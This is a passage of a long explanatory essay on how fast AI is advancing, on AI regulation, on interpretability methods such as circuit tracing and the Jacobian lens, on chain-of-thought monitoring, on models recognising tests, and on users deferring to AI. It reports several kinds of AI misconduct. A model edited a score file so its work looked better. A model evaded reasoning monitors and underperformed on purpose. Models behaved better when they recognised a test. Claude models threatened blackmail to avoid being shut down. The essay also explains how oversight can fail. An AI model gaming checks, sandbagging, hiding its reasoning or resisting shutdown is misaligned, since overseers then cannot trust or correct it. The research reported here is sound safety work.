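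METR investigated the pace of AI development inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, using unpublished results and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these guesses very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

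Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The comparison may also exaggerate the change, because progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

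Observers draw opposite conclusions from such figures. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's assessment puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal data with the forecasts and finds that real tasks are far messier than test tasks. From June to October, the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

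Both can be partly right. An agent that succeeds half the time can speed up a researcher who checks its work, even if it is too unreliable to run the project unsupervised. The figures are evidence of rapid progress and some acceleration, but not yet of a process that runs without people.

### What does a two-year rule meet?

Suppose a government begins to write a rule for the AI systems of today, and the rule takes effect *T* months later. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the systems that the rule meets can handle tasks longer by a factor of

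2^(T/d)

For a rule that takes 24 months, the factor depends heavily on which doubling time one believes:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in task length | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11 times | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 300 times | 300 hours |

The 7-month row uses METR's rounded doubling time for the long trend, and the 4-month row is close to its doubling time since 2023. A legislature that wants to act before systems' horizons more than quadruple has two doubling times to do so, which is 14 months at the slower pace and eight at the faster one.

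These numbers illustrate the pacing problem, but a model with a horizon 64 times longer is not 64 times as powerful or as dangerous. The horizon is measured mainly on software tasks with clear success criteria, at a success rate that would be unacceptable in most jobs. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues for two years, into a range that METR's older tasks could not measure.

How quickly a rule becomes outdated also depends on what it requires. A requirement to test a model on four-hour programming tasks would soon be useless, but a requirement to report serious accidents would still make sense after six doublings, provided that someone could recognise the accidents. Recognising them depends on how well people understand the systems, which time horizons do not measure. Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a frontier model, and the unexplained part could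 grow or shrink depending on how fast their methods improve.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring staff or grading exams, and placed stricter duties on riskier uses. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators had to add such rules to a bill they were already negotiating. They reached a political agreement in December 2023.

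The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, in August 2026. The whole process took about 63 months. At a doubling time of seven months, that is nine doublings, or a factor of about 500. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and later.

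Slow lawmaking only partly explains this delay, which looks like a clear case of the pacing problem. Legislators needed about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for a kind of product that the original draft had barely considered. Much of the remaining time was a deliberate grace period for companies to prepare. The legislators already had a bill open, and a government that started from nothing in November 2022 would probably have taken longer.

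The Act also shows how legislators can prepare for change. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, so this threshold may become a poorer guide to what a model can do. But the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and a code of practice supplies much of the technical detail. This fits Collingridge's thinking, since these rules are easier to correct than the Act itself. Whether officials can correct them fast enough depends on their knowledge and staff, which the Act cannot guarantee.

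### The case that there is time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, think this whole debate pays too much attention to the speed of development. They argued this in an April 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, and have since defended it in a newsletter of the same name. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity is, and expect it to have profound effects, but "on the timescale of decades", a phrase from the essay that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes.

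They argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that a long chain of events lies between the two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides this chain into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI. Next, individuals learn to use the product, perhaps to build simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt to it, which may require many people to change together.

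Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models remove only some of these limits. Makers of self-driving cars have to wait for failures on real roads to learn from them, and the public may not want to be part of the experiment, as Ajeya Cotra says in her debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives citizens, companies and governments many chances to shape what AI does.

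They also distrust the statistics that seem to show rapid adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but this shows only that many people were curious enough to try it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and adoption may have sped up since, but they show that access to a technology can spread much faster than serious use of it.

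This account fits a hospital that wants to automate triage well. The hospital has to buy the software, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, and other hospitals can learn from its mistakes before they follow. The account fits an AI company much less well, because a developer can use a new model in its own research without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents at a rate of $2,400 a day, up 62% in a month. People could lose control of an agent there before anyone outside the company had used it.

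Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that improves its own design can't remove external limits, such as the time an experiment takes or a rule that a human must approve a decision. So they doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. METR's findings at Anthropic make that caveat more important, though they don't establish that recursive self-improvement has been achieved.

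Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, because a criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers can use a new model on the day it appears. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of the economic argument but thought AI's dangers were less normal. He argued that governments may need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling dangerous products, because new abilities can surprise even a model's developers.

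Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. They agreed that attackers need not wait for organisations to adapt, and based this part of their case on "resilience", spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They warned that extraordinary restrictions punish companies for what others might do and can bypass democratic procedures. Such restrictions may also fail, because AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, which made it possible, at great cost, to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect rival states to match the most advanced models within months.

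This is a strong argument against relying on bans alone. But resilience also takes time to build, and much of that work falls to the same governments that created the problem by acting slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government has become rigid and slow to adapt, and warn that it may have to adopt harsher and less effective measures if it fails to invest in resilience. Their disagreement with people who fear a fast takeoff is therefore partly about what AI can do and partly about which institutions can still act in time.

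### Should developers slow down?

If governments can't act faster, AI companies could slow down. Activists proposed this first, and the industry took it up in 2026. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

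Some proposals demand much more than others. An evaluator inside a company can tell the public how fast the company is moving but cannot slow it down. METR's work at Anthropic shows that even this reporting is limited, because the company could remove the evidence. Coordination between companies would do more to slow development, but it is harder to achieve because each company loses if it slows down and its rivals don't.

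On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post that AI could soon accelerate nearly every field "beyond what humans can understand or monitor" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). An Anthropic employee had just claimed to have used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang found it hard to imagine that people could stay in control of unrestrained recursive self-improvement, and he criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable.

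Wang's warning shows what a well-placed executive believes, but it doesn't prove him right, and it came without a plan. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang did not promise that Meta would slow down or ask the government to make it slow down, Common Dreams reported. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein saw no risk of superintelligence and thought the danger lay with the people who control the technology.

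The US administration has refused to slow AI development. President Donald Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. That month, Meta, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their technology, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'*. Opponents of a slowdown commonly argue that China would take the lead, and that delay would postpone cures for diseases and other benefits. The first argument is weaker against an agreement that includes China, though someone would have to verify that both sides were keeping it. Postponing the benefits would be a real loss, which supporters of a pause have to weigh against the harm they hope to prevent.

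How much a slowdown would help depends on its form. Suppose again that a rule takes 24 months and the horizon doubles every four. If every frontier developer stopped for six months and then resumed at the old speed, the horizon would be about 23 times longer by the time the rule was ready, instead of 64 times. If they instead slowed to a doubling every seven months for all 24 months, it would be about 11 times longer. Neither slowdown would help if legislators used it as a reason to postpone the rule.

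## How well do developers understand the systems they build?

A slowdown would also give researchers time to find out how the models work. Dario Amodei wanted that time more than a year before he called for pacing the frontier. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he wrote that AI companies do not understand how their own creations work, which he called "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He compared training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but does not decide the plant's exact shape. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another.

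This admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic, because a company gains little by telling customers that it can't explain its product. Amodei did have some reasons to stress the problem. He hoped that interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, and he used the need for time to argue for restricting chip exports to China. But Bengio and colleagues' survey describes the problem in much the same way, so the claim does not depend on his motives.

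### Four meanings of "understanding"

People call four different kinds of knowledge about an AI system "understanding", and developers have them to very different degrees. The developer of the model behind the hospital's triage system might know how the training worked. It might be able to explain, from the model's internals, why one elderly woman came fortieth in the queue. It might be able to predict how the system would rank patients after a chemical spill, even though nothing like that appeared in the training data. Or it might know everything the model can do, including things the hospital has never asked for, such as finding security flaws in the hospital's own network.

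Developers know the training procedure best, but they can infer little from it about the resulting system. Amodei notes that people understand many things, such as economies, snowflakes and brain development, in principle but not in detail.

Explanations of particular outputs exist for a minority of the short prompts that researchers have studied, and even those are partial.

Averages are easier to predict than particular acts. METR can extend a trend in time horizons, but Amodei says developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they did not intend, and so struggle to rule it out.

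Capability tests give only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may have needed a different request or better software around it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on this surrounding software, called the harness. Safety filters raise the same difficulty. Amodei points out that the only way to learn that a "jailbreak" exists, a trick that gets a model to give forbidden help, is to find one that works.

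### How researchers trace an answer

Interpretability research mostly aims to explain outputs, in the hope that better predictions will follow. Two papers Anthropic published in March 2025 are examples. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have derived the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

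The researchers began by recording the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. This was easy because they had access to the whole network. But the numbers are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts.

Next, they decomposed the activity into "features", which are patterns that often match something a person can name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this by training a second network to imitate part of the first. In simplified form, if *x* is the activity that enters a layer and *y* is what the layer produces, the second network computes

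a = f(E·x)  and  ŷ = D·a

Here *a* lists how active each feature is, *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *f* sets weak values to zero, and *ŷ* is the imitation of *y*. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

The first term keeps the imitation accurate, and the second keeps most features switched off, so that a person has fewer to examine. The number λ sets the balance between them. (In the full method, a feature can also contribute to later layers.) The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but only around a hundred were active at each word or part of a word. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Some features respond to Texas, for example, and others to the idea of a capital.

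They then traced how the features led to the answer. One feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and a feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. In an invented example, if a "say Austin" feature receives 3 units from the Texas features, 2 from the capital features and 1 from activity that the imitation failed to capture, the trace accounts for five-sixths of its input. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only those with the most influence on the answer. This typically keeps a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behaviour. In the Dallas case, the remaining graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also included a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the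 same time.

All this describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original model, so the last step is to intervene in the original. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it gave "Sacramento". These results are better evidence than a plausible story told after the answer is known, because the explanation implied what the interventions should do, and they could have shown it to be wrong. The test is still coarse, because the researchers usually change a whole group of features together and look for the layer where the change has the largest effect.

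### What stays dark

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and even those explanations cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues tested their imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model. It produced the same next word as the original on half of the prompts, in a sample that left out the easiest words and those the original got wrong.

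Sometimes the method misses the most important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to pick the year World War II ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model said "B" because B was the label of the correct option, but not how it had identified that option. The model did that in its attention mechanism, which the method takes as given. In another case, the model received a garbled request for malicious software, and almost all the activity the graph showed for the request was unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues call such gaps "dark matter".

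By July 2026, Anthropic had a cheaper method and had applied it to larger models. Wes Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the activity at the last layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. To read some activity *h*, they compute

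lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

*W* is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens and the patterns it picks out the J-space.

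When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" before the model answers "8". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the answer changed to "6" when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant". One replacement can also affect many answers. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave the capital as Beijing and the currency as the yuan.

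The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but a small part of that activity can have a large effect on the model's output. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They divided the pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6% or 7% of the pattern, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. When they suppressed the J-space altogether, the model still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

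Nobody has a good figure for how much of a model people understand, and neither the quarter of prompts nor the 10% measures it.

The lens also misses things that could matter for safety. It can identify only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and it lists them without showing how they relate. The lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. They recommend using the lens to look for problems but do not claim that it is sufficient. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic. This is useful because almost all the other evidence comes from the company that built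 the models.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected something like a medical scan for AI within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful models might come sooner. Interpretability methods have since been used in real audits. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance. The model edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The test detected one problem, but researchers can't tell whether they are detecting most problems without knowing how many there are. They can get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking other teams to find it. Several teams have succeeded, some with interpretability tools, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that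 arose by accident.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it produces the next word. For longer reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model needs many steps to plan something harmful, some of those steps may appear in the chain of thought, where anyone can read them.

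OpenAI has said that monitoring this text helped it reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo. In mid-2025, several of its researchers co-wrote a paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile".

A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which a user had suggested an answer to a mathematical problem. The model worked backwards from that answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it, but the written steps looked like ordinary working.

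The evidence has also weakened with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately underperform on a test without being caught.

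Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's findings on its tendencies are more reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But if the flagging relies on written reasoning, fewer flags could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was less visible. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

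The design of models could make the problem worse. Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly. A model built this way can do more work before it writes anything, so it needs to write less. According to Fortune (2026), the safety experts who objected mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

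### When a model recognises a test

Developers cannot reliably see what happens inside a model, so they depend on testing its behaviour. They give it a chance to cheat, for example, and see what it does. The results are useful only if the model would act the same way in a real situation.

Models can often tell whether a conversation is a test or real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about each one, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated, in effect, how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1. The models' results ranged from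 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

This measures what models can do when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. Separate evidence suggests that some models raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

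A further experiment with the Jacobian lens suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened blackmail in this test, but the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Switching off those patterns could also have disturbed something else in the model, so the experiment does not establish how it would treat a real executive.

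However, other evidence suggests that a model that recognises a test may still give an honest result, though the tester can no longer assume that it will. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

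*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. Counting such remarks won't catch every case of a model recognizing a test, because all the models in that paper distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity, whether or not they said so.

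### Does control require understanding?

Roman Yampolskiy, whose four kinds of control appeared earlier, has tried in a series of papers to prove something close to the claim that nobody can control a system that nobody understands. He argues that a complete explanation of a very large model would be as complicated as the model, so nobody could understand it, while an explanation short enough to follow would leave something out. People also can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because anyone who could work out its every decision would be as intelligent as the system. If people can neither fully explain nor fully predict a system, they can't verify that it will be safe in every situation, so any assurance of safety is only probable.

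Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, that a superintelligence would find any gap in its safeguards, however small, so safeguards that only probably work offer no protection. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that safety measures are either "good enough" or not. Yampolskiy was less absolute than Hunt. He thought research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, which might be better than nothing.

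The argument about prediction proves less than it seems to. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict that it will win, and can switch it off at any time. People can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps if they know the system's goal. Yampolskiy's best reply is that nobody can verify a frontier model's goals, and that such a model, unlike a chess program, may act on far more than a chessboard. The dispute then depends on whether people can know a model's goals well enough, which requires evidence rather than proof to settle.

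People have also used many things safely before they could explain them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used ether and its successors since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics work. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824. In each case, people learned from trials and experience what dose or pressure was safe.

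That history includes many exploded boilers and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children after its makers failed to test its effects in pregnancy. People learned the limits of these technologies partly from such disasters, and could then change the design or withdraw the drug. They could not correct their mistakes this way after an irreversible loss of control over AI.

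Another, more basic difference is that a pill acts the same way in a trial as it does after it is sold, so what doctors learn in the trial carries over. The blackmail experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is true of AI models. If a model behaves differently because it is being tested, developers cannot rely on trial and error in place of an explanation of how it works.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't make control impossible. Some safeguards do not depend on what happens inside the model. A hospital can keep its triage system off the internet without knowing how it ranks patients, though such limits are harder to keep on an agent that needs wide access to do its job. Developers can also gain some control from partial understanding. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked. They then had it report,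 without interruption, on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the ethical concepts that the training had added to its J-space, the score rose to 0.22. They could change the behaviour and show what had changed it, although they tested only one small model on 27 cases.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected when they were being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that the company had installed software that cut pollution during official emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI companies can similarly monitor how models behave in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could be made to explain it, whereas nobody wrote the patterns in Sonnet 4.5. The road tests also required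 cars that were already in use, and those cars had been polluting for years.

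## Do people treat AI as a god or a supreme authority?

If developers can explain only part of what their models do, most of their customers can explain even less. The argument about godlike AI also depends on the claim that people tend to defer to systems they do not understand. Some writers go further and claim that people have begun to deify AI, which means treating it as divine or as an authority that no one may question.

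Evidence that people defer to AI does not show that they worship it. Wiener's castaways obeyed the lots they drew without thinking the lots were divine, and a person who lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband may likewise think it is only a clever program.

### Gods, robots and animals

Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, tested whether people think of machines and gods in similar ways. They asked 76 psychology students at a French university, with an average age of 19, to rate gods, AI, robots, humans and animals on questions adapted from a scale of attitudes toward God. Six questions were positive, such as whether the student could trust the being to protect and care for them, and four were negative, such as whether the student could see it as bad. When the researchers grouped the five kinds of being by how similar their ratings were, AI and robots were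 close together, with gods next to them, while humans and animals formed a separate group.

The details of this finding don't support the idea that people revere machines. The link between attitudes to gods and attitudes to machines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for the negative questions and only 0.07 for the positive ones. Students who felt angry or disappointed with gods tended to feel the same about machines. Deference would require trust, but whether students trusted gods was a poor guide to whether they trusted machines.

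In a second experiment, 49 people in France saw strings of letters and decided as fast as they could whether each was a real word. Some of the words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and others were neutral, such as "silhouette". Just before each string, a phrase flashed up referring to divine, artificial or natural entities, or to something unrelated. People usually recognise a word faster after seeing something with a related meaning. After the phrase for artificial entities, participants recognised religious words in 593 milliseconds on average and neutral words in 652, a gap of 59 milliseconds. The gap was the same after the phrase for divine entities, but after the phrase for natural entities it was only 8 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from chance.

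Spatola and Urbanska describe this as an implicit association, but each phrase stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second, which is long enough to read. They also suggest that people in both experiments may have been sorting things into those like them and those unlike them, and so grouped gods with robots simply because neither is human. Both samples were small, one consisted entirely of psychology students, and both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed. The participants probably knew AI mostly from films, in which it is often all-powerful.

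### Magic, awe and astrology

Marketing research offers better evidence that ignorance matters. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested how much people knew about AI and found that those who knew less tended to be more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives of a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

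Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it. Students who knew less were more willing to use it for their assignments, and receptivity was higher in countries with lower AI literacy. The researchers suggest this is because AI now does things that seem to need human qualities. Someone who knows how a model matches patterns can see how it might predict whether a joke is funny without having a sense of humour. To someone who doesn't, this looks like magic, and the awe they feel makes them keener to use AI. In the last study, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more about AI were more receptive. This is what one would expect if the sense of magic was responsible.

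The participants who knew least about AI also tended to think it less capable and less ethical, and they feared it more, which is not how people treat an oracle. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI rather than willingness to obey it, and people can enjoy a technology that seems magical without trusting its advice. Still, the results give companies a reason to keep their products mysterious, and the researchers recommend that marketers emphasise the magic.

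Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, came closer to testing belief. They had 238 people fill in astrological and personality questionnaires and play an investment game. Each person then received fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received positive predictions and half received negative ones. They rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it felt.

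People who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. With other factors held constant, someone who rated the astrological prediction one point higher rated the AI's prediction about 0.31 points higher. Based on the statistical model, the participant who believed most in the paranormal would rate the AI's prediction about 1.6 points more valid than the one who believed least. Lee and colleagues had expected analytical thinkers to find the AI more credible than astrology, but they found no clear effect of thinking style.

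They call this pattern "rational superstition", which may be too strong. Some people rate everything highly, and they would produce the same correlation without being superstitious about AI. Belief in the AI's predictions was more closely tied to belief in the personality predictions than to belief in astrology. Participants also rated the AI about two-thirds of a point more credible than astrology. The largest effect was that people rated unfavorable predictions 1.19 points less valid, whatever the source, which suggests they were not very deferential.

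### What people write to Claude

Students in a laboratory may behave differently from people using a chatbot alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real use, analysing 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often an AI assistant could leave people less in charge of their own lives. They define a person as losing power in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, for example when a user hands a moral judgment to the AI.

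Sharma and colleagues also measured four "amplifying factors" that might make the harm more likely. One is authority projection, placing an AI assistant above oneself as a source of definitive guidance. They stress that this need not be harmful, since patients rightly treat doctors as authorities.

No person read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and left about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on a four-step scale for every kind of harm and every amplifying factor. It then wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, with phrases that illustrate what users wrote without quoting them exactly. The scale for authority projection ran as follows:

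| Level | How the user treats the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | The user disagrees freely |
| Mild | As an authority on some subjects | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly, as having better judgment than the user | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

Users count as treating AI as an authority only if what they say places the AI above them. Someone who asks for help with 20 decisions and follows the advice every time does not count unless they also say that the AI's judgment is better than theirs. Being polite doesn't count, and neither does telling the model that it is an expert lawyer, which is a common trick for getting better answers.

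Severe authority projection appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. It was much rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300. The severe category of authority projection includes users who address the AI as a parent or a master, as well as those who treat it as divine.

Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations by the role that users gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser, with titles such as "Sensei". The others, from most to least common, were servant to the user, owner or master, spiritual or divine figure, and parent or partner. In the spiritual group, users called the AI "goddess", "Lord" or "Archangel Michael" and asked it for channelled messages. Some asked its permission to go to sleep. Some let it decide about marriage or a career, while others kept some judgment of their own.

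### Role play and false alarms

In the second-largest group, users make the AI call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues' rules do not count this as authority projection, and they acknowledge that the classifier included these conversations by mistake. Another group contains 15 to 20 cases with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the AI's replies. It also includes creative role play and "pet play", in which one partner pretends to be the other's animal.

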